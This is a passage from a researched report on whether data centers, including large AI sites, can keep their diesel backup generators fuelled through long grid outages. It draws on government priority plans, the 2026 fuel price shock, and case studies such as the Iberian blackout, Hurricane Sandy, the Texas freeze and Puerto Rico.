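The full UK plan is restricted, so outsiders can't check whether its list names data centers. The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The technology department's announcement, DSIT's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), promises closer planning with the industry but doesn't mention fuel. Officials had earlier discussed allocating diesel to data centers if the grid had to cut power, according to DCD's trade press report *UK government could ration diesel supplies to keep data centers up*.

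A UK operator would be unwise to count on the plan. Bolton Council's *Business continuity management for fuel shortages* warns that most organizations won't receive priority fuel. Marsh Commercial, an insurance broker, notes that the government has never formally implemented the plan, so its priorities are untested.

EU law requires member states to hold emergency oil stocks and to have procedures for restricting fuel use, which can include giving certain users priority. Each country chooses those users, so a data center in Ireland could be treated differently from one in Germany. The EU also classes data centers as critical digital infrastructure, which requires operators to meet security obligations but doesn't entitle them to diesel.

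The Defense Production Act lets the US president require suppliers to fill certain orders first, and some states can set fuel aside for priority users. No federal rule appears to give data centers, as a group, standing priority for fuel. The operator of a site that runs emergency-call or military systems could still persuade officials to give it high priority.

New Zealand's planning showed how hard it is to rank data centers for fuel. MBIE's *Fuel Response Plan 2026* (2026), a business ministry briefing, set out five draft priority bands, with life-supporting services first and most ordinary businesses fourth. Companies and other fuel users told officials that many customers do both critical and non-critical work. This is especially true of data centers, since one building can host both hospital records and video games.

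The government later simplified the list. The New Zealand National Party's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026) includes health, emergency services, courts, "money services" and essential utilities among the critical users. A data center that processes bank payments might qualify, while one that trains AI models probably wouldn't.

New Zealand officials preferred to allocate most of the remaining diesel by price, which would suit AI companies. A GPU in one of Microsoft's 140 kW racks accounts for about 2.3 kW, including cooling. Generating that power would take around 42 cents' worth of diesel an hour at the earlier price of $2.61 a gallon. If the chip costs $60,000 and lasts five years, it costs about $1.37 an hour whether it runs or not. Diesel could therefore triple in price and still cost less per hour than the chip. AI companies could outbid most other buyers,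 unless the government stepped in or there was no fuel to buy.

### Waivers for drivers and fuel

Governments can relax limits on truck drivers' hours to get more fuel delivered. US truck drivers may normally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, and must stop driving once they have worked 70 hours in eight days. A driver on daily 12-hour shifts would reach the 70-hour limit on the sixth day. Federal or state emergency declarations can suspend these limits for drivers carrying emergency supplies. This would help most in outages of a week or more.

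In the United Kingdom, the fuel industry must request longer driving hours, and the transport department must approve them. The government also trains military drivers to make deliveries and has a reserve fleet of tankers, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains.

Fuel waivers let suppliers sell diesel that doesn't meet the usual standards. In an emergency, the US Environmental Protection Agency can issue them for up to 20 days at a time. During the 2026 shortage, Australia lowered the minimum flash point of diesel (the temperature at which its vapor can ignite) from 61.5°C to 60.5°C until the end of September, according to Allens' *Government responses to fuel supply constraints*. The change lets importers buy from more refineries, but it doesn't help a terminal that has fuel but no electricity.

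### Whether contracts hold

Suppliers say good contracts work in disasters. In *Data Centers and Information Companies*, Foster Fuels offers data centers guaranteed response times and priority agreements, and lists Superstorm Sandy and the 2017 hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria among the emergencies it has worked in. Mansfield Energy also recommends long-term agreements with delivery guarantees, and remote monitoring of tank levels so the supplier can see when a site is running low. Both companies sell these services, and neither reports what share of its deliveries arrived on time.

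The most detailed criticism comes from Jim Kelly of Enchanted Rock, a company that sells gas-fueled backup power and would benefit if data centers gave up diesel. Kelly argues that a retainer doesn't give a supplier more trucks when everyone in its region orders fuel at once, and that some contracts let the supplier withdraw in an emergency. But he quotes a New Jersey data center executive who said that contracts with two suppliers had helped after Sandy. The executive's company found that a supplier has to be able to work without grid power, and it later added suppliers from outside the region.

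A long blackout could reduce gas supplies just as it reduces diesel deliveries, because gas wells and some pipeline compressors need electricity. In arguing for gas, Kelly cites a pipeline trade association's figure that pipelines have delivered about 99.8 percent of the gas that customers had firm contracts for, but that is an average over many years, most of them without a regional blackout.

The Australian Logistics Council's *Diesel Fuel Prioritisation* (2026) raises similar doubts about delivery, arguing that when supplies tighten, "prioritisation decisions do not translate into delivery". The council doesn't sell backup power, but it represents freight companies, which want diesel for their own trucks. A contract can still help when fuel is rationed. Mondaq's *Diesel shortage in Australia*, an article for construction companies, explains that a site's access to fuel in a tight market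 depends partly on how much its supplier has already agreed to provide.

Disagreement over whether fuel will arrive is mostly about how large an area loses power. If one city loses power, tankers can load at terminals in the next one, and a contract with a guaranteed volume is good evidence that fuel will arrive. In an outage across several states, the same supplier may have no working terminal within reach. It is reasonable to count the full contracted volume in a local outage and half or less in a regional one. If the outage covers most of the country, it is safer to count only the fuel already on site.

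### The 2026 diesel price shock

The 2026 conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil tanker route, and tested fuel supplies without a general power failure. By April, diesel prices had risen by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent elsewhere, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Most of the industry was exposed because diesel generators made up 81 percent of the global market for data center backup power in 2025, according to market research cited in OPIS's *Data Center Expansion Increases Demand for Diesel Fuel*.

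For sites on reliable grids, higher fuel prices are a small problem unless operators respond by holding less fuel. The Uptime Institute suggested that such sites could temporarily lower their minimum reserves to avoid buying at high prices. If the 120 MW site waited to buy 24 hours of fuel during a 40 percent price rise, it would save about $200,000 if prices later returned to normal. It would also cut its autonomy by a day while supplies were unusually uncertain, which seems a poor trade for a site full of expensive chips.

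Some operators may also test their generators less often to save fuel, as a Malaysian computer scientist warned in FMT's *Surge in diesel prices may see increase in data centre fees* (2026). The Uptime Institute says most sites don't need weekly tests and recommends testing monthly, or at least quarterly. While prices were high, it favored short quarterly runs. That would save some fuel, but a weak starter battery could go unnoticed for three months.

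Operators can also use hydrogenated vegetable oil, often sold as renewable diesel. Many generator makers have approved it, and microbes don't grow in it as they do in biodiesel blends. It cost about 10 percent more than ordinary diesel in Europe before the conflict, but by April it was sometimes cheaper. Trucks still have to deliver it, so it helps more with a shortage of diesel than with a shortage of drivers or working terminals.

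The Uptime Institute's account describes the shock as a cost problem and names no data center that ran out of fuel. The closest known case of a physical shortage was in Bangladesh, which imports 95 percent of its oil and gas. On 20 April, the country's mobile operators warned that they couldn't keep their networks running without more fuel, as The Star's *Bangladesh faces telecom shutdowns from Middle East fuel crisis* (2026) reported. Grid power was failing for five to eight hours a day in many areas, and each of the operators' data centers burned 500 to 600 liters of diesel an hour during the cuts.

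Hasan's *Telcos warn of nationwide disruption amid energy crisis* reports that the operators wrote of "dangerously low fuel reserves" at several vital sites. Local filling stations couldn't supply enough diesel, and police barriers slowed deliveries between districts. The operators asked to get fuel directly from the depots. Telecommunications already counted as an essential service in Bangladesh, but an executive quoted in The Financial Express' *Power, fuel crisis pushing mobile networks to tipping point* said this status wasn't working in practice.

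The three main operators' data centers and switching hubs used a total of 27,196 liters of diesel a day, which is tiny by the standards of AI data centers and would fit in a single tanker. The letter was a plea for help, so it may have described the situation at its worst. Neither newspaper reported that a data center had shut down.

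## Checking the estimate against blackouts of a day or less

In a blackout of less than a day, a site with 24 hours of fuel needs no deliveries, so whether it keeps running depends on its own tanks and engines. The best-documented case is the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Most large data centers there appear to have kept running. Where a large site is known to have lost power, the reported cause was a generator failure rather than an empty tank. Some small sites ran short of fuel.

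### How long the grid was down

The blackout began at 12:33 in Spain (11:33 in Portugal), when the grid lost about 15 GW in five seconds. The peninsula then separated from the rest of the European grid and lost all its power. Shreedhar and colleagues report that the grid returned after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A Spanish site running at its design load, with only the 12 hours of fuel that the Tier Standard requires, would have run out four hours before the grid returned.

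Few sites run at their design load, though. On the fuel curve used earlier, 12 hours of fuel lasts about 16 hours at 70 percent of design load. If 15 percent of the tank is empty or unusable, the load has to be nearer 60 percent for the fuel to last that long. So a data center with the minimum fuel could have got through the night in Spain at half its design load, but probably not at full load.

Many places also got power back well before the whole grid did. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported restoring the country region by region. All its substations had power by 4:00 the next morning, and by 7:00 it was meeting 99.95 percent of demand. Beck Peccoz (2025) told network operators at the RIPE 90 meeting, in the talk *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, that power returned to ESpanix, an internet exchange point, at around midnight. That outage lasted about eleven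 and a half hours, just inside the 12-hour standard.

Other accounts disagree about how long the outage lasted. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports power cuts of up to ten hours, while emergenCITY, a German research center involved in the same study, gives about 23 hours. The longer figure doesn't fit the grid operator's timeline.

ESpanix says its data center building has feeds from two substations, which is unusual in Spain, but a blackout of the whole peninsula cut off both.

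### What operators reported

Spain had 156 operating data centers and Portugal had 41, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025). A few days later, BeBeez's *How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?* (2025), republished from Data Center Dynamics, listed eight companies that said their sites had kept running: Equinix, Iron Mountain, Start Campus, Nabiax, Data4, Nixval, Global Switch and Edged. Posts by NTT staff suggest that its Madrid site did too. Equinix said its data centers had been fully operational throughout, while Edged reported no "significant impact".

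The article doesn't give how long any of the eight ran on generators or how much fuel they had left. It is mainly useful as evidence that the batteries and generators took over properly at many sites on the same afternoon, as they did in the Virginia load transfers. Unlike in Virginia, the sites couldn't go back to the grid after half an hour.

ECO News' *Blackout was a “litmus test” for the batteries* (2025) reports that the switch to generators at Start Campus in Sines, Portugal, worked as its chief executive had expected. The generators ran on hydrogenated vegetable oil from Galp and Repsol, but the article doesn't make clear whether either company delivered any during the blackout. Only one building was in use at the time, and Start Campus had simulated a grid failure the previous year, before it opened.

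UpCloud (2025), a cloud provider, reported no visible interruption at its Madrid data center, although the site had less redundancy than usual while it was on generators. Some of its outside network links dropped briefly because other companies' equipment had restarted. Colt, a network company, reported in *How we responded when the lights went out in Spain and Portugal* (2025) that every technical site it owns ran on generators or batteries, and that many of the faults customers reported came from power cuts at the customers' own premises.

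The best fuel figure comes from the status log of a tenant, the network company M247. *Spain* (2025) reported in the evening that M247's Barcelona data center had a stable load and at least 37 hours of fuel left. The log doesn't state its time zone, so the update came between seven and ten and a half hours into the blackout. If no fuel had been delivered by then, the site must have started with at least 44 to 47 hours of fuel. This is close to the 48 hours that Microsoft gives as its maximum, and a 16-hour outage would have used only about a third of it.

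That also limits what we can learn from the blackout about larger reserves. A site that ran for 16 hours had at least 16 hours of usable fuel, but this doesn't confirm the other 30 hours of its stated reserve. The blackout was also in late April, so it didn't test how long the fuel would last under summer cooling loads.

### Sites whose generators failed

The clearest failure was at the LS2 data center in Lisbon. WebTuga's *Power Outage in the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a hosting company's notice to customers, says that LS2 switched to generators with brief instability. At 15:37, about four hours into the blackout, the generators failed. The building had no power until the grid returned, possibly as much as eight hours later.

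The generators were still out of service when WebTuga wrote its notice after grid power returned, so another blackout would have shut the site down as soon as its batteries were empty. WebTuga said it had begun preparing to move to a different data center, partly for this reason. The generators later went back into service.

M247's site in Madrid also ran normally at first. Then a generator failed under load, and the company reported a major outage. By the evening, staff had dealt with the generator fault and were trying to restore enough power for minimal service. NetActuate, another network provider, had milder trouble in Madrid, where "momentary generator issues" combined with unstable networks briefly cut off customers who had no other connection.

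The reliability figures given earlier would predict a few failures like these. With the values Marqusee and Stringer recommend, a single well-maintained generator has about a 2.5 percent chance of leaving its site without power within 12 hours. If all 197 data centers in the two countries had depended on one such generator each, about five would have lost power. With engines as unreliable as the poorly maintained ones in Hong Kong, the number would have been almost 40.

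Real sites can do better or worse than this, because many have spare engines and some have faults that stop several engines together. Still, the few reported failures are much more consistent with good maintenance than with bad, unless dozens more went unreported.

### Sites that ran low on fuel

In the talk, Beck Peccoz lists small data centers among the things that went off "over time", along with mobile networks and regional broadcasters. The main data centers stayed up, "with one notable exception". Beck Peccoz says generator tanks ran empty because tanker trucks could not be refilled, as filling stations had no power and traffic jams blocked the roads.

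One small data center in Madrid had a single generator and not enough diesel. Staff drained fuel from their own cars, and the site had 20 minutes of fuel left when grid power returned. This can work only on a very small scale. A site drawing 100 kW burns roughly 30 liters an hour, so one 50-liter car tank would run it for more than an hour and a half. The 120 MW site in the earlier example would burn more than 600 car tanks of diesel every hour.

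Airbus nearly had to shut down a much more important site, its main data center in Madrid. The generators worked, but the site was short of diesel, and suppliers were overwhelmed with calls from other customers. Briefly's *Airbus*, a summary of an interview in The Register, quotes an Airbus executive: "We were a few hours from a datacenter shutdown." Airbus has since decided to hold enough fuel for several days without deliveries and to sign priority supply contracts in Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

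Even a loaded fuel tanker could get stuck in traffic. A Spanish public water company needed a police escort to get one to its operations center. In Portugal, the telecoms company MEO had to ask the civil protection authorities to help refuel its generators, which a representative called "not practical at all" in Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*.

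Operators also had little time to order more fuel by phone. Beck Peccoz estimates that the mobile networks lasted about two hours for data and four for calls. A site with 12 hours of fuel that waited until its tanks were half empty would have tried to call its supplier after six hours, when mobile calls no longer worked. ESpanix had a satellite phone, but the people it wanted to reach had no working phones. It has since changed its emergency plan so that senior managers go to the data center if the power fails.

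These delays did little harm to sites with 24 hours of fuel or more, because the grid came back before they needed a delivery. If the grid had stayed down for three days, the same jams and dead phones would have affected those sites too.

### Why falling traffic doesn't mean failing data centers

Internet traffic fell sharply within minutes of the blackout. Hohlfeld and co-authors measured a drop of 33 to 70 percent at four of the peninsula's largest internet exchange points. Traffic at one exchange in Madrid fell from its normal level of around 1,000 gigabits per second to about 252, according to Converge Digest's *Madrid Internet Traffic Dropped 75% During Power Outage*.

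Internet traffic can fall during a blackout while data centers are still running, because most traffic starts with someone using a device. When a home loses power, its router goes off, and the household stops requesting web pages and video. If 70 percent of a data center's users lose power, its traffic can fall by about 70 percent even if none of its servers stop. A traffic drop of up to 70 percent therefore doesn't show that up to 70 percent of the data centers shut down.

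The traffic that remained, which settled at about the level of a normal night, supports this explanation. Business and gaming traffic almost disappeared. According to emergenCITY's account of the study, the most resilient traffic included international transit, which passes through the region between other places. Transit doesn't need local users to have power, but it needs the routers in the region's data centers to be on.

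The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the internet addresses they can reach, gives a better sign of whether the equipment has power. If a network's routers lose power, its announcements soon disappear, whether or not anyone was using the network. Belson (2025) found in *Sin Luz, Sin Internet* that traffic in Spain fell by 66 percent in the first half hour. In Portugal, where traffic halved almost at once, the announced address space shrank by only about 8 percent.

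Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, reached a similar conclusion after seeing no significant change in the more than 1,400 connections through which RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, collects routing data. Some individual blocks of addresses in the two countries vanished when the grid failed, some stayed visible throughout, and others had trouble only hours later. They suggested that the first group had no backup power and that the last group had run out of it.

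Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted* (2025) also reported a further drop in Portugal's address space after 16:00 UTC, about five and a half hours into the blackout. But the equipment that went offline late may have been outside data centers. NetActuate reported that unstaffed carrier sites, such as those that amplify the signal in optical fibers, went offline as their local backup power ran out.

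Internet traffic and BGP routing data may not show how much AI computing stops in a blackout. A training run exchanges most of its data between GPUs in the same building, so stopping it might barely change the site's internet traffic. The site's routers, on their own backup power, could also keep announcing the same addresses after the GPUs shut down.

### The power failure inside a large data center

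Hours into the blackout, diesel generators at a major data center began to fail and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld reports that this partial failure disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout of two countries had.

The difference probably arose because the blackout mostly cut power to users, while the routers that served them stayed on and kept announcing the same addresses. The generator failure shut down routers in a building where many networks meet. The number of connections to an exchange point's route server, a machine that passes announcements between its members, fell substantially. Networks elsewhere then had to find other paths, and monitors around the world recorded the changes.

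Hohlfeld doesn't name the building, but it may be the "notable exception" in Beck Peccoz's talk. Going by customers' records, there may have been a large failure in Madrid in the early evening. BeBeez cites data showing that the satellite internet service Starlink diverted its Spanish customers through other countries from 16:11 UTC (18:11 in Madrid). M247's log shows that it first reported problems at 16:25. Tailscale's *Madrid DERP Server Degredation* (2025), a status page for a private networking service, also begins at 16:25 and records a "full service disruption" at its Madrid provider five minutes later.

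If both logs use UTC, all three problems began within 15 minutes of each other. One building could have failed, or several networks could have lost the same carrier. Tailscale's provider restored connectivity about 35 minutes after declaring the disruption, while Starlink's diversion lasted until 04:21 UTC the next morning.

### Italy, Chile and Barcelona

Two other national blackouts lasted about as long. In September 2003, Italy's grid separated from the continental grid and collapsed, and the last customers got power back after about 18 hours. Shreedhar and colleagues count this blackout and the Iberian one among the few European grid failures that outlasted the 12-hour fuel standard. On 25 February 2025, a blackout hit most of Chile in mid-afternoon, and most customers had power again by the next morning.

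There is little public evidence about individual data centers in either blackout, so these two events are more useful for judging how long a national grid can take to restart than how well backup power works. Together with the Iberian blackout, they suggest that 12 hours of fuel is too little for a national blackout, and that 24 usable hours would have been enough in all three for a site whose generators kept working.

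A smaller but better-documented event occurred in Barcelona on 26 October 2025, when a disturbance in the local supply moved an Equinix data center onto its generators. ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025), a tenant's status notice, reported more than 30 hours of fuel on site, a spare generator still available and no effect on customers' equipment. The grid around the site was still working, so the event tested the switch to generators but barely tested the fuel supply.

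### How complete the record is

Most of the success stories come from companies that sell reliable data center space or services, which had a strong incentive to publicize a good result. The failures came to light because the tenants WebTuga and M247 explained why their own services were down, and because researchers identified the failure in the large data center from network measurements, in a study published a year later.

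The day after the blackout, the exchange operator DE-CIX said that its infrastructure had remained fully operational. Three DE-CIX researchers later contributed to the study that revealed the generator failure. Both accounts can be true, because DE-CIX rents space in other companies' buildings and its own equipment could have stayed on while its members' routers lost power.

The record is good enough to show that most large sites survived. If half of them had failed, many more tenants would have complained and far more addresses would have disappeared. But the record is too incomplete to distinguish a failure rate of 2 percent (4 data centers) from one of 10 percent (20). Failures at small sites are the most likely to be missing, since those sites have fewer customers to notice and often no press office.

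The successes were also easier to achieve than the 12-hour and 16-hour figures suggest. A site that got grid power back after eight hours counts as a success even if it had only nine hours of fuel. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long most of the Iberian sites had to run without the grid.

| Site | Time without grid power | Fuel held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites of the eight operators BeBeez lists | Up to 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Not published | Kept running, by their own account |
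| M247's Barcelona site | Up to 16 hours | At least 37 hours left that evening | Still running at the last update |
| Airbus, Madrid | Up to 16 hours | Enough for "a few hours" more at the worst point | Kept running |
| Small data center, Madrid | Up to 16 hours | 20 minutes left, after staff drained their cars | Kept running |
| LS2, Lisbon | Up to 12 hours | Not published | Generators failed after 4 hours, and the site stayed dark until the grid returned |
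| M247's Madrid site | Up to 16 hours | Not published | A generator failed, causing a major outage |
| Large data center in Hohlfeld's study | Not published | Not published | Generators failed hours in, and parts of the building lost power |
| Equinix, Barcelona, October 2025 | Not published | Over 30 hours | Kept running |

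## Checking the estimate against outages of days to months

At least three data centers have run on diesel for six weeks to three months after a disaster. Floodwater was the most common known reason that sites lost power during long grid outages, and none of the named sites ran out of fuel only because a truck came too late. All of these sites were much smaller than an AI campus, so they are better evidence about engines and repairs than about supplying fuel at large scale.

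### Hurricane Sandy, New York, 2012

On the evening of 29 October 2012, Hurricane Sandy pushed seawater into lower Manhattan, and the area lost grid power. Most of it had power again within about five days. Some data centers stayed on diesel for weeks or months because the flood had destroyed the equipment that connected their buildings to the grid.

These data centers had generators on the upper floors of tall buildings and most of their diesel in the basement. DCD attributes this layout to rules that New York adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pumps lifted the fuel to the generators, so a flooded basement could stop them even if they were undamaged.

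Peer 1, a hosting company at 75 Broad Street, had a generator about 17 floors up. The generator burned as much as 40 gallons of fuel an hour, and the basement tank held 20,000 gallons, as Thibodeau reported in *How do you get hundreds of gallons of fuel up 17 stories?* (2012). If no one else had used the tank, it could have supplied Peer 1 for almost three weeks. After the flood disabled the pumps, the company had only the fuel in small tanks upstairs, enough for about six hours.

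Peer 1 warned customers that it would have to shut down, and many switched off their servers. But the site's manager, Michael Mazzei, began organizing people to carry diesel up the stairs. Moving 55-gallon drums one flight at a time was too hard, so they changed to five-gallon containers. An early attempt to pump the fuel up the building failed. About 30 people took part at the peak, and no more than five worked for Peer 1, its head of operations told Dice (2012). The rest were customers and friends. A full tank upstairs lasted about four hours. In live updates on the Green Data Center Blog (2012), one customer warned that they couldn't keep carrying fuel around the clock for days.

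They carried fuel for about 60 hours, until Peer 1 found the pumping equipment it needed. Even at 40 gallons an hour, that was at most 480 five-gallon containers. The 120 MW site in the earlier examples would need one about every two seconds.

Peer 1 also had trouble with cooling. Mazzei turned off air conditioners to save fuel and let the temperature rise. One room depended on the building's cooling system, which had no power, so staff brought in outside air. This worked until other companies' generators started nearby and their exhaust got into the air supply. Peer 1 then had to switch off a few customers.

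Mazzei says the site relied on a single generator for ten days, although the head of operations recalls a second, portable generator arriving after about three days. With the 1,100-hour average used earlier, one engine has about an 80 percent chance of running for ten days without failing. Peer 1 stayed on generators for about four weeks, until the building got a temporary grid connection in late November.

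Internap, another provider in the same building, lost power. *NYC Outages* (2012), a mailing-list post by virendra, relays a company notice saying that the flood had destroyed Internap's diesel pumps and left its generators with five to seven hours of accessible fuel. People were also evacuating the building, so Internap had nobody there to help customers shut down their equipment. Peer 1 began with about the same number of hours of fuel, but it kept running because it drew only about 400 kW and had enough people to carry diesel.

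Datagram, an internet provider less than 200 yards away, had redundant fuel tanks and pumps. The surge ripped the tanks' bolts out of the concrete and destroyed the riser, the cabling that carried power up the building. Datagram ordered a 2 MW rental generator, but heavy traffic and restrictions on entering the flood zone delayed it until 2 November, according to Data Center Knowledge's *After Sandy* (2012). Service returned the next day, about five days after the surge.

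Datagram ran on diesel for three months while it waited for the landlord to repair the riser, and at one point it had three generators on the street. The copper for a temporary riser cost at least $400,000. The company's founder, Alex Reppen, told DCD that one generator on the street failed because of dirty fuel. Vendors were selling heating fuel as generator fuel, and Reppen tried to filter it in buckets.

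Data Center Knowledge's *Diesel* (2012) reported three days after the storm that most other data centers had switched to their generators without trouble. Many were relying on priority fuel contracts, although trucks had to get past flooded roads and abandoned cars. Some sites needed no deliveries. Cloudflare's equipment at one Equinix site, for example, ran on generators for eleven and a half hours before grid power returned. Peer 1 and Datagram are also evidence that deliveries worked, because neither reported running out once it had a way to get fuel from the street to an engine.

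### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down about half of the generating capacity in Texas, and the grid operator ordered blackouts to prevent a complete collapse. Some customers had no power for up to four days. Nearly 70 percent of customers on the main grid lost power at some point, for 42 hours on average, according to a University of Houston study cited by DCD (2021).

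Data centers seem to have had shorter outages. Digital Realty lost grid power for 10 to 14 hours at a time at some Houston sites and 6 to 12 hours at some Dallas sites. Some of its buildings never lost grid power. Every provider that DCD interviewed had at least 48 hours of fuel. An operator with full tanks could get through several of these cuts before needing a fuel delivery, but nobody knew in advance how long the cuts would last.

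Getting more fuel was hard. Texas had plenty of diesel, but suppliers without electricity couldn't pump it into trucks, and in many areas the roads were so icy that no trucks moved for days. An employee of one operator told Data Center Knowledge that the company ran all its Texas data centers on generators for two days and couldn't get fuel from its usual suppliers. It eventually bought some from another state.

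Digital Realty had a contract with Foster Fuels that guaranteed a truck at any site within 24 hours. Foster brought diesel from neighboring states, once sending a convoy from Louisiana. The trucks arrived close to the 24-hour limit. When Digital Realty redirected deliveries from Houston to Dallas, the trucks had to drive at about five miles an hour on the ice.

This is better evidence for refueling contracts than a supplier's advertising, because the customer also said that the supplier delivered on time. But the contract worked because Louisiana still had fuel and electricity. Foster also gave Digital Realty the same priority as the US disaster agency and the Defense Department, which few customers can get.

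The closest known call to running out of fuel was at the Infomart in Dallas, an Equinix building that carries much of the region's internet traffic. One person heard that an Equinix site in Dallas had eight hours of fuel left, and a manager at Akamai, a large tenant, heard 12 to 16 hours. Both reports are secondhand. Equinix said it gave customers regular and conservative estimates of its fuel levels. The Infomart kept running and later returned to grid power.

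Some other data centers did lose power. Availity, a healthcare technology company, said its main network went down because its Dallas provider's switch to backup power failed. The bus company Greyhound and California's Medi-Cal health program also blamed outages on weather-related data center failures in Texas, and the city of Austin's own data center went down. None of these organizations reported a site running out of fuel.

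Cold caused problems that a generator test on a mild day wouldn't reveal. At some sites diesel turned to gel, and at others the engines wouldn't start, which often happens because starter batteries fail in extreme cold. Transfer equipment and cooling systems also malfunctioned at temperatures they weren't designed for. All 12 of CyrusOne's Texas data centers stayed up, and the company reported "just some minor cooling issues," according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Data Centers Rely on Generators Amid Power Emergency*.

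At least ten other operators told DCD that they had kept running, TRG Datacenters and Netrality among them. TRG Datacenters (2021) topped up its tanks, brought in a reserve tanker and switched to generators before the worst of the storm. Netrality's building in Houston had 65,000 gallons of fuel, enough for seven to ten days. At the burn rate used earlier, that implies an average load of about 4 to 6 MW, while the 120 MW site would use that much fuel in eight hours.

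The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs a supercomputer, has no diesel generators. It kept grid power only because the state treated it as critical infrastructure, and it voluntarily cut its load from about 6 MW to less than 1 MW for most of the week. Staff left one cooling pump running to keep the water in the pipes from freezing. Pipes burst in another university building across the street. An AI hall without backup could also have burst pipes if it lost power in severe cold, and might then need repairs before restarting.

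### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to nearly every customer. The last of them got power back about eleven months later, according to *Infrastructure Resiliency in the Context of Puerto Rico* (2020).

HUB787, a building with a data center and a landing station for undersea cables, ran on generators for 42 days in a row. Evertec's managers told investors in *EVTC Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) that the company, a payment processor, ran on diesel for about 45 days without interrupting processing. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but Evertec's is stronger because a listed company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors.

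Each run lasted a little over 1,000 hours, close to the average time before a well-maintained engine fails. A site with one engine would have had about a 40 percent chance of avoiding a breakdown, and the engine would have been due for two oil changes. Both sites therefore probably had spare engines and people to service them. With one spare and the 37-hour repair time used earlier, a breakdown would have had about a 3 percent chance of stopping the site.

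Four weeks after the storm, the island's telecommunications alliance warned that its members' generators at the main telecom centers weren't meant for long continuous use and would begin to fail, as Donelan reported in *Puerto Rico* (2017).

Neither HUB787 nor Evertec has said how much fuel it stored or how often trucks delivered more. HUB787 almost certainly needed deliveries. As the storm hit, Donelan estimated in *Puerto Rico just lost internet?* (2017) that cable landing stations typically have 30 days' worth of diesel and large data centers have 3 to 14 days' worth. BTW Media explained that Puerto Rico imports its fuel and has almost no pipelines for it, so deliveries depend on ports and trucks. Mobile operators across the Caribbean had trouble getting enough fuel and transporting it, according to GSMA's *Mobile Industry Impact and Response in the Caribbean* (2018).

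BTW Media reported that FiberX, a data center near San Juan, advertises that it can run for about five days on 1,000 gallons of fuel. That implies a load of roughly 120 kW, less than half the full output of one of its two 250 kW generators. With one generator at full output, the same fuel would last less than two and a half days.

Evertec also had to help its staff get to work, because gasoline was scarce, schools had closed and people queued for hours for food, water and cash. It provided daycare, food and water and helped employees get gasoline. It finally paid a contractor about the price of a month's diesel to speed up its reconnection to the grid, presumably because its managers expected a long wait otherwise.

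Evertec's computers kept running, but payments fell to less than 10 percent of their normal volume in the first ten days because shops and banks had lost power and phone lines. Internet traffic fell in a similar way during the Iberian blackout.

The clearest failure was at the Punta las Marías cable station, where the operator shut down the power system because of flooding. Kuhl wrote in *Hurricane Maria* (2017) that the shutdown affected internet capacity throughout South America. Donelan reported in the same source that the power system was working again by 23 September, three days after the storm.

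### Ukraine and Nigeria

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid since October 2022, so businesses there use generators regularly. But the grid has usually supplied power for part of the day. In February 2026, most regions had rotating outages, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). Kyiv had hourly rolling blackouts, according to the ministry's *Denys Shmyhal Reports on Progress in Addressing Emergencies in Kyiv* (2026).

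Even a few hours of grid power a day make it much easier for a data center to keep running for months. The table shows this for the 120 MW site at full load, with diesel at the earlier price of $2.61 a gallon.

| Time without grid power each day | How long 48 hours of fuel lasts | Tankers needed per day | Time until an oil change at 500 hours | Diesel cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 days | 25 | 3 weeks | $15.6 million |
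| 12 hours | 4 days | 12 or 13 | 6 weeks | $7.8 million |
| 6 hours | 8 days | 6 | 12 weeks | $3.9 million |
| 1 hour | 48 days | 1 | 16 months | $0.7 million |

Mechanics can also service the engines while the grid is on, which matters most at a site without spares.

The diesel in the table costs about $180 per megawatt-hour, roughly twice the assumed grid price of $90. A Ukrainian clothing company told Fortune (2026) that running on its generator costs only 15 to 20 percent more than grid power. That figure comes from one small firm with a 35 kW generator, and it depends on local electricity prices.

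Public evidence from Ukraine is better for telecom networks than for data centers. The mobile operator Kyivstar had more than 3,500 stationary generators connected to its network in November 2025, according to Capacity's *Kyivstar CEO says Russian attacks are pushing power grid to the limit* (2025). Its chief executive said its margin of safety shrank with every attack. Another operator, Vega, told dev.ua that its customers in Odesa and Kharkiv kept service through blackouts of more than 120 hours.

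Data centers in Ukraine appear to use ordinary backup equipment. Serverdale's *A data centre in Kyiv*, a hosting company's sales page, lists a UPS, connections to two substations, and diesel generators that can be refueled while they run. Ageyev, head of the cloud provider De Novo, wrote in *Drone Attack on AWS Data Centers. Why Cloud Architecture Matters* (2026) that harsh conditions test Ukrainian data centers every day, but he gave no figures for generator hours or fuel.

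One of De Novo's outages had little to do with fuel. De Novo (2025) reported that its data center lost power on 26 April 2025 while staff were replacing the UPS. The site has a Tier III design, which should allow such work without an interruption. The failure took down the government's Diia app and some banking services, and De Novo needed nearly six hours to restore service, according to The Record's *Ukrainian state and banking services restored after data center outage*.

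Ukraine has been able to import diesel from neighboring countries, and trucks and mechanics have kept working through the war. Even so, hospital staff told MSF, the medical charity, that they had so little fuel that they ran their generators only in the most critical situations.

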